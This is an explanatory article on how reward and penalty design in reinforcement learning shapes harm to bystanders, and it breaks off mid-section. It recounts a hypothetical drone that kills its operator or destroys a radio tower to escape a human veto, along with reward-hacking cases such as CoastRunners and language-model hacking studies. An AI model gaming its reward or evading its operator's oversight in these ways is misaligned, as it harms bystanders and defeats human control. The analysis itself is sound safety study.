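# How reward structure decides whether a reinforcement learning agent harms third parties

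## Rewards, penalties and people outside the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots, driving systems and language models. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that have led to higher total reward. Because training uses only this number, the agent's treatment of people outside its task depends on whether and how effects on them change the reward.

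Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave a well-known illustration at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. He described a drone training in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator who approved or forbade each strike. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) quotes him as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat". In his account, the operator's refusals deprived the drone of points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower instead, which stopped the refusals from getting through.

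None of this happened, even in simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces a correction that the Society added to its website on 2 June 2023. According to the correction, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke", and the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told Full Fact that the service had run no such simulation. In *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, Tuquero (2023) rated the version that spread on social media false. Hamilton stood by the reasoning, however, and said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore an argument about what a certain reward would favour, not evidence of how any trained system has behaved.

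### States, actions, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation at a given moment. For the drone, that means which missile sites still stand, what the operator has ordered and whether the radio link works. An action is anything the agent can do in that state, such as firing on a site or holding fire. The reward is the number, positive or negative, that the agent receives after each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Fire on every site" is one policy, and "fire on every site unless the operator forbids it" is another.

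Many agents see only part of the state. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the state of the world from the agent's observation of it, which may be noisy or incomplete. Incomplete observations can lead to harm because a drone whose sensors detect vehicles but not the people in them cannot learn to treat an occupied truck differently from an empty one, whatever reward its designers set.

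One step's reward seldom settles what an agent should do, because an action can pay nothing now and a great deal later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, where an episode is one complete run of the task. In symbols, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ once more. Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the total finite when a task has no end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent takes account of nothing beyond the immediate reward. One can also read $1 - \gamma$ as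 the chance that the episode will stop at the next step. Where the length of the task is fixed and known, $\gamma$ can simply be 1, and the return is then a plain sum.

Discounting also applies to negative rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives 100 steps after the act that caused it counts as only about 37 when the agent chooses. Discounting alone can therefore make harm that takes a long time to appear count for little in the agent's choice.

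Outcomes also depend on chance, since a missile may miss or an operator may change an order. The best policy for a given reward is the one with the highest expected return, meaning the average over everything that might happen. Strictly, to say that a reward "makes" an agent do harm is to say that the best policy under that reward does harm. A particular learning program may or may not find that policy.

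In these terms, the first half of Hamilton's story can be reduced to simple arithmetic. He gave no figures, so suppose that each destroyed site earns 10 points, that two sites stand, and that the operator forbids the second strike. Obeying earns 10 points, while killing the operator and then destroying both sites earns 20. The second policy scores higher even if the drone has no hostility towards the operator and no concept of a person. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy there, made much the same point to DefenseScoop. He said that surprising behaviour in such agents rarely comes from some higher understanding followed by a revolt against the controller, and has more to do with agents "taking the directions literally or finding hacks in their reward system". His example was a program that learned to avoid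 losing at Tetris by pausing the game before the last brick fell.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that Hamilton left unstated. Killing the operator earns the drone more points only if it may fire when nobody answers. If each strike needed a positive "yes", killing the operator would end the strikes and the points, so the best policy would keep the operator alive and the radio working. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* raised a similar question at the time about how a system that supposedly required human approval for lethal force could have got round it. The simulation would also have to include the operator as an object that a weapon can hit, and lift the veto once the operator was gone. Otherwise the drone could never discover the trick by trial and error. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the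 Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he did not think it could have happened as described. His doubt is reasonable for a weapon under military review. The calculation is still sound if the assumptions are granted, and it is not specific to weapons.

### Who counts as a third party

The points for destroying missile sites are the drone's task reward, the part of the reward given for doing the assigned job. A third party is a person or other being whom the agent affects and who is neither its designer nor part of its assigned goal. A technician inside the communication tower would clearly be one. The operator is a less obvious example because the operator works with the drone, but the goal of destroying missile sites doesn't include the operator, and the task reward in the story gives the operator's life no weight. The missile site's crew are not third parties,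 even though they may suffer the most, because harming them is part of the assigned job. Whether anyone should assign that job is a separate question from its side effects.

The definition includes "other being" so that animals count as third parties. *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, describes a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, though outdoors it may be unable to avoid running over ants. The spilled coffee and the dead cat are both side effects, meaning unintended results of what the agent does, but only the cat is a third party. *Be Considerate* (2021), a paper on agents whose objectives may be incomplete, takes up the view that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economist's term for harm that falls on others. On that view, there is no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone welcomes,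 and whom a change hurts matters much more than how large it is.

### Three kinds of penalty

A designer can discourage an agent from harming third parties by subtracting a penalty from its reward. The agent's behaviour depends heavily on what triggers the penalty.

An action penalty is a negative reward the agent receives whenever it performs a listed act, regardless of the outcome. If the list includes "firing at the operator", the drone loses points for every such shot, even one that misses.

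An outcome penalty is a negative reward that the agent receives whenever a listed harm occurs, whatever caused it. For example, a drone penalized for any death on its own side loses the same number of points whether its own missile or an enemy missile kills the operator.

A cause-based penalty is a negative reward that the agent receives only when its own actions cause harm. To apply one, the designer needs a baseline to measure harm against, such as what would have happened if the drone had done nothing. With that baseline, the drone loses points for killing an operator who would otherwise have lived, but not for killing one whom an enemy missile would have killed anyway.

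The table shows how one version of each penalty applies to five events. The action penalty covers firing at the operator, while the other two cover any death on the drone's own side.

| Event | Action penalty | Outcome penalty | Cause-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone fires at the operator and misses | Yes | No | No |
| The drone fires at the operator and kills them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
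| The drone destroys the tower, killing a technician inside | No | Yes | Yes |
| An enemy missile kills the operator while the drone does nothing | No | Yes | No |
| The drone destroys an empty tower | No | No | No |

The last row is the second half of Hamilton's story. He said that the trainers told the system not to kill the operator and took points away if it did. That description fits all three penalties, because an ordinary killing is at once an act, a death and a case of causing one. None of them penalizes an attack on the empty tower, so the drone can substitute one harmful act for another. To penalize that attack, the designer would have to list something else, such as strikes on friendly equipment or loss of contact with the operator. The three kinds of penalty would again give different results for loss of contact, since storms and enemy jamming also break radio links.

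Moral philosophers have long drawn similar distinctions. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, sketch two families of moral theory for use in training agents. Utilitarians judge an act by the well-being it produces, so a utilitarian might lie to save a life. Deontologists judge an act, loosely, by whether it follows a set of rules, so one who holds that lying is wrong might tell the truth even if a person dies as a result. An outcome penalty resembles the utilitarian approach and an action penalty the deontological one, but the match is loose. For example, a utilitarian would also count benefits to the operator, while an outcome penalty counts only the listed harm. Ecoffet and Lehman also note that many deontological theories treat doing harm, such as punching a stranger, as worse than failing to prevent the same harm. A cause-based penalty with a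 do-nothing baseline builds that asymmetry into the reward, so the drone in the fourth row loses no points for failing to shoot down the enemy missile, even if it could have.

Enough reward elsewhere can offset any of the three penalties, because the reward is a single number. Much work in the field rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) objects that such a signal allows actions to be good in only one respect and bad in only one respect. The paper treats the ordinary reward as a basis for prudence, roughly the agent's own advantage, and argues that morality needs a separate reward function, though it concedes that even this function allows for only one kind of moral reason. In a drone with one combined reward, a dead operator and a wasted missile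 are both subtractions from the same total. *The War Zone* asked why the imagined programmers had only deducted points for attacks on friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks outright. Such a block, or veto, removes harmful actions from the agent's options, so the agent cannot take them however much reward they would bring.

An agent also receives a penalty only after it has caused harm. *Social Impact* points out that a robot whose finished policy is perfectly safe may still hit people or throw coffee while it explores. Researchers therefore do much of this work in simulation. Some also keep a second score, which the agent never receives, to record harm whether or not the reward includes it.

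### The corridor example

Examples with drones and missile sites are too complicated to compare carefully, so a simpler one is used from here on. A delivery robot stands on its dock with one parcel. It earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for each step, which is a common way to reward speed. The short route to the destination runs down a corridor, which a bystander is blocking. The bystander is a third party because they neither ordered the parcel nor have any part in delivering it.

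The robot has three options. It can push through, which takes 2 steps and injures the bystander. It can take another route, which takes 6 steps and injures nobody. Or it can stay on the dock, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. To keep the sums simple, we assume that the robot knows the layout and sees the bystander, that each action always has the same result, and that $\gamma$ is 1.

| Choice | Steps | Delivery reward | Step costs | Return | Bystander |
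|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 2 | 10 | −2 | 8 | Injured |
| Go round | 6 | 10 | −6 | 4 | Unhurt |
| Stay on the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unhurt |

With no penalty, the robot pushes, because pushing has a return of 8, compared with 4 for going round and 0 for the remaining option. The last column isn't used in the calculation. Because the reward doesn't include injury, the ranking would be the same if the obstacle were a curtain. A mild discount doesn't change the ranking either. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with the delivery reward arriving on the final step, the returns are about 7.9 for pushing and 3.7 for going round.

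*Social Impact* describes the general pattern with its own delivery robot. If the designer rewards only speed, the behavior that earns the most reward may have harmful side effects, and a robot can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to list them all for each task. The corridor example has just one bystander and one possible injury, and later sections change one of its features at a time.

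## What happens to people the reward leaves out

The robot in the corridor injures the bystander, but the injury adds nothing to its reward. If the bystander stepped aside, the robot would take the same route for the same return and have no reason to follow them. A robot would be hostile only if its reward increased with injuries, and it might then take a detour to cause one. The corridor robot is indifferent to the bystander, meaning that what happens to them has no effect on how its policies rank.

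Most later work cites the version of this point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). In its example, an agent has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If only moving the box earns reward, the agent will probably knock the vase over. Amodei and colleagues argue that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to everything else, and that the agent may then cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. The size of the disruption makes no difference because it doesn't affect the reward. They also explain that side effects tend to be bad rather than neutral because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. They credit an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents"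 with a version of the same idea.

### A theorem about relabelling harm

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, states this indifference as a theorem. The title refers to AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that future machines should relate to people as a mother relates to her child. Balogh argues that a machine would have to learn to care first, so the paper treats the learning agent as the child.

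The child lives in a small simulated world where people get thirsty. Anna and Béla are there from the start, and Cili and Dani join later. A request for water arrives with probability 0.5 per step, and the child has two steps to serve it. The water may be clean or poisoned. At each step the child can give water to someone, replace the water, work on a task of its own for a reward, or do a faster version of that task for 1 point more. The fast version uses up whatever time remains to serve a pending request. The two events that count as harm are a lapse, when a request passes its deadline unserved, and a poisoning, when anyone receives poisoned water.

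The theorem concerns a child that maximises only the return from its own task:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_o(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the child's neural network, $r_o(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward its own task gives for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events. The theorem concerns two copies of the world with the same starting states, effects of each action, observations, task rewards and discount factor. The child starts with the same network and learns by the same rule in both. The copies differ only in which outcomes are labelled harmful or harmless, and these labels can differ in any way. For example, poisoning might be labelled harmful in one copy and relief from thirst in the other. According to the theorem, $\theta$ goes through exactly the same values in both copies as the child learns,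 so the child ends up with the same behaviour.

The formula for $J$ does not include the labels, so $J$ is the same function in both worlds. The learning rule uses only $J$ and the initial network, which is also the same in both, so the first update is identical. Each later update then starts from identical networks and is identical too. Balogh also checked this numerically by inverting every harm label, and the child's training remained identical to the bit.

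In a later test with four people, the child trained this way let requests lapse at a rate of 0.354 per step. This is about the rate for a child that never stops working to answer a request. A request takes two steps on average to arrive and lapses after one step of fast work, so such a child misses about one every three steps. Some harm in that world is unavoidable, and a policy that kept harm as low as possible had a rate of 0.0118. The child had not learned to avoid poisoning people, but its poisoning rate rounded to zero because it almost never gave anyone water, since doing so earned it no reward.

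The indifferent child therefore constantly neglected people but injured almost nobody. Whether neglect counts as harm depends on the definition. An outcome penalty would count every unmet request, while a cause-based penalty with a do-nothing baseline would count none, because the requests would also have gone unmet if the child had done nothing.

Balogh concludes that no learning rule can make the child care about another person if everything it learns from, including its reward, the behaviour it imitates and the praise it receives, is independent of what happens to that person. The child needs at least one "witness", Balogh's term for a source whose signal depends on the person's outcome. It also needs some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Designers can build that in, or it can come indirectly through the child's own interests, for example if the child receives a token of thanks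 worth 3 for bringing clean water to the right person. Thanks of a fixed size lose their effect once the reward for the child's own task is large enough. Balogh finds the same weakness in fixed penalties but not in vetoes.

The theorem is close to a restatement of its assumptions. It doesn't show that the child ignores people, since the child could observe who was thirsty and would have used that information if it had helped with the task. Balogh rules out reading the theorem as proof that care can't arise from richer training, or that what a language model already knows about care has no effect on its behaviour. Ordinary development may also break the assumptions. If engineers discard every version of an agent that hurts someone in testing, their choice depends on the harm labels, so the process as a whole is no longer indifferent to those labels, even though the reward is.

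### When indifference turns into harm

Let $G_h$ be the highest return from policies that harm a given person, and $G_s$ the highest return from policies that don't. An indifferent agent's best policy harms that person whenever $G_h > G_s$. In the corridor, $G_h$ is 8 and $G_s$ is 4, because the bystander is in the way and going around them takes time.

An agent can also harm people who aren't in its way. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) describes a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules but drives fast through puddles and soaks people on the pavement. If the car's objective is to minimize travel time, this is the best way to drive, because the pedestrians don't delay the car but slowing down to avoid splashing them would.

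Harm to third parties also depends on what the agent can observe, as with the drone that detects trucks but not the people in them. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a car whose sensors cover only the road surface, which means its designers have shifted the burden of avoiding accidents onto pedestrians.

Sometimes the person or animal is itself a source of reward. Cows and other harmless creatures are easy food in the survival game Craftax, so killing them raises an agent's score, as Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) explain in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a similar real accident in South Korea, where a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it. Whether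 or not that cleaner learned from rewards, an agent rewarded for collecting dust would have the same incentive if its sensors made the same mistake. Being a source of reward can also protect someone, as in the water world, where the token of thanks gives the child a reason to look after whoever is thirsty.

Finally, a person may be a rival for something scarce. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied this case in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), using a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival carries no reward or penalty for either agent, so the only possible motive is competition over the apples.

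The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long agents stayed out of the game after being hit. They trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting and measured how often they fired while both were in the game. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. When firing rates changed during training, they almost always rose.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose the grid yields one apple every 5 steps and two agents share them equally, so each collects 0.1 apples per step. An attack takes 5 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing and so gives up 0.5 apples. If the rival then stays out for 25 steps, the attacker gains the rival's share, which is 2.5 apples. If the rival stays out for only 4 steps, the attacker gains 0.4 apples, less than it gave up. And if apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them up, the attacker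 gains nothing by removing the rival. Leibo and colleagues give this last reason to explain why even their most far-sighted agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant.

Agents with a higher discount factor also attacked more, probably because the extra apples arrive only after the rival has gone. Agents with larger neural networks attacked more too. According to the researchers, hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so smaller networks were less able to do it.

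In Gathering, the rival can shoot back, so the game is not a pure case of indifference to a harmless bystander. Leibo and colleagues' payoff analysis found that most of the settings that posed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side has reason to attack both from greed for the other's apples and from fear of being removed first. Some of the firing may therefore have been defensive. Still, the reward did not directly favour harming the rival, and the aggression came from the supply of apples and the length of the removals. Researchers still use the game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, tests policies written by language models in a version where both apples and removed players return after 25 steps.

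*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a simpler case, an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'. The reward left out both the race and the other boats. Leaving out the race made circling the best policy, and the crashes were a side effect of that policy. The case illustrates how an incomplete reward can lead to harm but doesn't measure the harm, because OpenAI published no count of the crashes and the only boats hit were in a video game.

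### Why omitted people can lose everything

In Gathering, any apple one agent collects is lost to the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a general model of this kind of trade-off in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and asked how bad the outcome gets if a powerful agent keeps optimising an incomplete objective.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off when any of them increases. A robot acts for the person, but its objective includes only some of the attributes. Three assumptions matter most. First, the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. Formally, a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute. Second, each attribute has a minimum value. Third, the objective never changes, and the robot pursues it as far as the constraint allows.

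Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. To see why, suppose the robot had stopped while an omitted attribute was still above its minimum. It could then lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes. This would increase the objective, so the robot could not have finished optimising.

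Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Under the shared constraint, the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path, with a starting point chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and a minimum of zero for every attribute.

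| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's objective rises throughout. The total value rises at first, because revenue and engagement start out low and are easy to improve, but then falls below where it began. Someone who checked only the first half of the results would conclude the system worked well.

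The first theorem leaves open whether the person ends up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal", since the minimum might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions for a guaranteed loss. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Optimising any fixed objective that omits something then eventually brings the person's utility down to any given level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds whichever attributes the designer picked and however the robot optimises.

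The model includes only one person's utility, so a bystander counts only if that person cares about them. The proof also depends on shared resources. If a bystander's welfare uses nothing the robot could use elsewhere, lowering it frees no resources, so the robot has no reason to do so.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The robot could leave every attribute its objective omits at its initial value, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain for the person. They concede that this is hard when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown. Alternatively, the person could keep revising the objective, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or obstruct the revisions.

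More recent theory extends the result. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), an analysis of reward and behaviour in language models, proves that a policy can be optimal under an incomplete reward but strictly worse than another policy under the full one. It describes an agent that follows such a policy as rational rather than disobedient. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which an objective that includes every attribute people value can still lead to very bad outcomes, because it gets the trade-offs between them wrong. Adding the bystander to the reward is therefore not enough if their weight is too small. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify the reward in an astronomical amount of detail. It also shows that an agent with suitably limited capabilities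 can do better than the status quo with a much less detailed reward.

### More capable agents and faulty rewards

These theorems describe agents that optimise extremely well. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how trained agents behave as they become more capable. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards across simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then scored the agents on a "true" reward that the agents never received. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. They also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

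In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the decline came from a sudden change in behaviour at a certain network size, with little warning in the results from smaller networks.

In one traffic task, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, and the agent controls some of the cars. The true goal is a short average commute, but the agent is rewarded for a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the cars they controlled, which then never merged. The many cars on the highway drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the average commute also got longer because passengers in the stopped cars were stuck. The researchers could clearly label 23 policies for this task as acceptable or problematic, and they judged 7 of them problematic.

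A hypothetical example shows how average speed and average commute time can both rise. Suppose ten cars each have a kilometre to drive. If the tenth merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, and the average speed across all ten is 22.5. Once the tenth car's trip exceeds 140 seconds, the average commute is longer than if it had merged. The stopped car lowers the average speed by the same amount however long it waits, but every extra second of waiting lengthens the average commute.

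The reward counted the stopped passengers' speed towards the average but left out how long they waited. Other faulty rewards in the study omitted more. One counted speed only near the merge, which Pan and colleagues compare to a city that monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. In the glucose task, the reward counted a patient's health risk but not the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall, which would hurt a patient who needed the cheapest plan.

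A faulty reward can look sound when its designers first check it. Pan and colleagues found that the faulty and true rewards usually rose and fell together, even where optimising the faulty one eventually did damage. The two moved in opposite directions only in the merging task with the speed reward.

The agents in these experiments are now several generations old, and recent evidence on how capability affects behavior is mixed. It comes mostly from studies of reward hacking in language models, where a model scores well in ways its designers did not intend. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests of the same software. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. In *EvilGenie* (2025), more capable reasoning models from Anthropic hacked less often than weaker ones, but there was no significant trend over time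 across the full set of models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and better rewards both reduced hacking, yet a 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9 percent under the better reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite, with visible hacking appearing only above a certain model size.

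One likely reason for the difference from 2022 is that Pan and colleagues' agents learned their tasks from the faulty reward, while a language model has already been trained on much text about what people want. *SpecBench* attributes its result to stronger models being better at inferring what the tests are meant to check. That fits Balogh's caution about applying the indifference theorem to language models. But cheating on a test is different from hurting someone, so these studies are only indirect evidence about third parties.

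### Why most omitted people come to no harm

Much of the evidence above suggests that leaving someone out of a reward is usually harmless. A reward for delivering parcels omits nearly everyone on Earth, and the robot harms almost none of them. The water-world child poisoned almost nobody, the agents in Gathering had no motive to attack when apples were very abundant, and four of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty rewards did no damage to the true goal. One of those four rewarded a Riverraid agent for staying alive and shooting little, and left out the game's score. Better agents still scored more, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints.

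An agent that is indifferent to people harms them only when doing so increases its reward or avoiding it would reduce that reward, except in a tie. If the corridor and the detour were equally long, the robot would earn the same reward on either route, and chance events in training would determine whether it hurt anyone.

The objection is weaker for more capable agents. A person is safe from an indifferent agent if harming them brings it no advantage, or if it can't find or act on the advantage. Greater capability removes the second protection. Larger networks in Gathering learned to hit a moving rival, and larger networks in the merging task learned that stopping a few cars would speed up the rest. The reward favoured these harmful policies regardless of network size.

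We also can't infer much about how badly each person is harmed from the number of people harmed, because an indifferent agent doesn't weigh its gain against their loss. The corridor robot injures the bystander to save 4 steps. If the detour were only one step longer than the corridor, the return would be 8 for the corridor and 7 for the detour, so the robot would still take the corridor and injure the bystander.

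## How large a penalty must be to change behaviour

Suppose the corridor robot's designer subtracts a penalty $c$ for injuring the bystander. Pushing through now returns $8 - c$, while going round still returns 4 and staying on the dock 0. The robot still pushes through at $c = 1$ and even at $c = 3.9$, where doing so returns 4.1. At $c = 4.1$ it goes round, and raising $c$ to 4,000 changes nothing further. The behaviour changes only at $c = 4$, which is the return the robot loses by taking the longer route.

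The penalty threshold is the penalty size at which the best policy switches from harming to not harming. A penalty below the threshold lowers the robot's return without reducing the harm to the bystander. Doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 doesn't change the robot's behaviour if both values are below the threshold, and a designer who sees this might wrongly conclude that penalties don't work.

The threshold depends on how much reward the robot gives up by choosing the safe alternative. If there is no way round, the robot can only push or stay on the dock. When a delivery earns a reward of $V$, pushing returns $V - 2 - c$ and staying returns 0, so the penalty $c$ must exceed $V - 2$. This threshold is 8 for the original parcel and 998 for a parcel worth 1,000, so no fixed penalty will always deter pushing if the task reward can grow without limit.

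### When every route carries some risk

So far we have assumed that the detour is perfectly safe. Suppose instead that it has a 1% chance of injuring someone, perhaps at a blind corner, and that an injury doesn't stop the delivery. Taking the detour then returns $4 - 0.01c$ on average.

| Penalty $c$ | Push through | Go round | Stay on the dock | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3.97 | 0 | Push through |
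| 5 | 3 | 3.95 | 0 | Go round |
| 100 | −92 | 3 | 0 | Go round |
| 500 | −492 | −1 | 0 | Stay on the dock |

Going round is better than pushing once $c$ exceeds 4/0.99, or about 4.04. It is better than staying on the dock only while $c$ is below 4/0.01, or 400, so above 400 the robot never leaves. If an injury really is as bad as losing 500 points, staying is the right decision, because a delivery worth 4 doesn't justify a 1% risk of injury. But if the designer picked 500 only to be on the safe side, the robot is useless because it never makes a delivery.

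Both numbers come from one formula. For two policies $A$ and $B$, where $A$ does more harm, the threshold is

$$c^* = \frac{T_A - T_B}{h_A - h_B}$$

where $T$ is a policy's return before any penalty and $h$ is the average number of injuries per episode. In words, the threshold is the task return that the agent gives up for each injury it avoids. Unlikely harms therefore need larger penalties. If pushing injured the bystander only one time in ten and the detour were safe, $c$ would have to exceed 40.

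Some policies are not the best at any penalty. Suppose the robot can also edge past the bystander, which takes 4 steps, returns 6 and injures them 60% of the time. Edging past beats pushing only if $c$ is above 5, and it beats the slightly risky detour only if $c$ is below about 3.4. No penalty meets both conditions, so as $c$ rises the robot switches directly from pushing to the detour. If edging past caused an injury only 30% of the time, it would be the best choice for $c$ between about 2.9 and 6.9. Singh and colleagues give the general rule that a designer who varies only the weight on a penalty can reach only policies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the achievable combinations of average task return and average harm. No weight will select a policy inside that boundary, though such a policy may be a sensible compromise.

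### Step costs in a gridworld

The best policy also switches in a well-known gridworld from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, but there the reward for each step changes while the penalty stays fixed. The grid has four columns and three rows, and the agent starts at the bottom left. In the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) sorts the best policies in a gridworld by how unpleasant "life" is for the agent.

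| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | +1 |
| Row 2 | | Wall | | −1 |
| Row 1 | Start | | | |

Reaching either numbered square ends the episode. In AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.10*, the agent moves in the direction it selects 80% of the time and otherwise moves at right angles to it, with a 10% chance for each side. If the agent hits a wall or the edge, it stays where it is.

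The −1 square can be read as an accident with a fixed penalty of 1. The next table gives the best policy for each range of step cost, without discounting. The ranges and probabilities are calculated from the rules above. Each change carries over to the rows below unless a later row replaces it. The notation (3,1) means column 3, row 1.

| Cost per step | What changes in the best policy | Chance of an accident from the start |
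|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.022 | The agent takes no risks. Next to the −1 square, it steers into a wall or the edge until it slips to safety | 0% |
| 0.022 to 0.027 | At (4,1) it heads left and accepts a 10% risk of slipping into the −1 square | 0% |
| 0.027 to 0.045 | At (3,2) it heads up and accepts the same risk | 1.4% |
| 0.045 to 0.085 | At (3,1) it goes up past the −1 square instead of back round the long way | 1.4% |
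| 0.085 to 0.453 | At (2,1) it also takes the route past the −1 square | 2.7% |
| 0.453 to 0.731 | At (4,1) it steps into the −1 square on purpose | 3.6% |
| 0.731 to 1.564 | At the start it takes the route past the −1 square instead of the route along the top | 19% |
| 1.564 to 1.650 | At (3,1) it heads for the −1 square | 79% |
| Above 1.650 | At (3,2) it steps into the −1 square on purpose | 89% |

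The accident penalty is 1 in every row, yet the chance of an accident ranges from 0 to 89%. Doubling the step cost from 0.75 to 1.5 does not change behaviour, but raising it from 1.5 to 1.6 increases the accident rate from 19% to 79%. At 1.6, each further step towards the +1 square loses so much reward that the agent gets a higher total by ending the episode quickly with an accident.

A penalty is large or small only relative to the other rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, including the penalty, the best policy stays the same. If the designer makes only the time pressure ten times greater, a penalty that used to prevent accidents may no longer do so.

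### Agents that stand still

In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to drive fast laps in a racing game by rewarding it for progress along the track. With no penalty for touching the walls, the agent ground along them in sharp curves instead of braking. When the researchers added a fixed penalty for wall contact, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still, depending on the size of the penalty.

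They solved the problem by making the penalty depend on speed:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} - c_w \lVert \mathbf{v}_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{while the car touches a wall}$$

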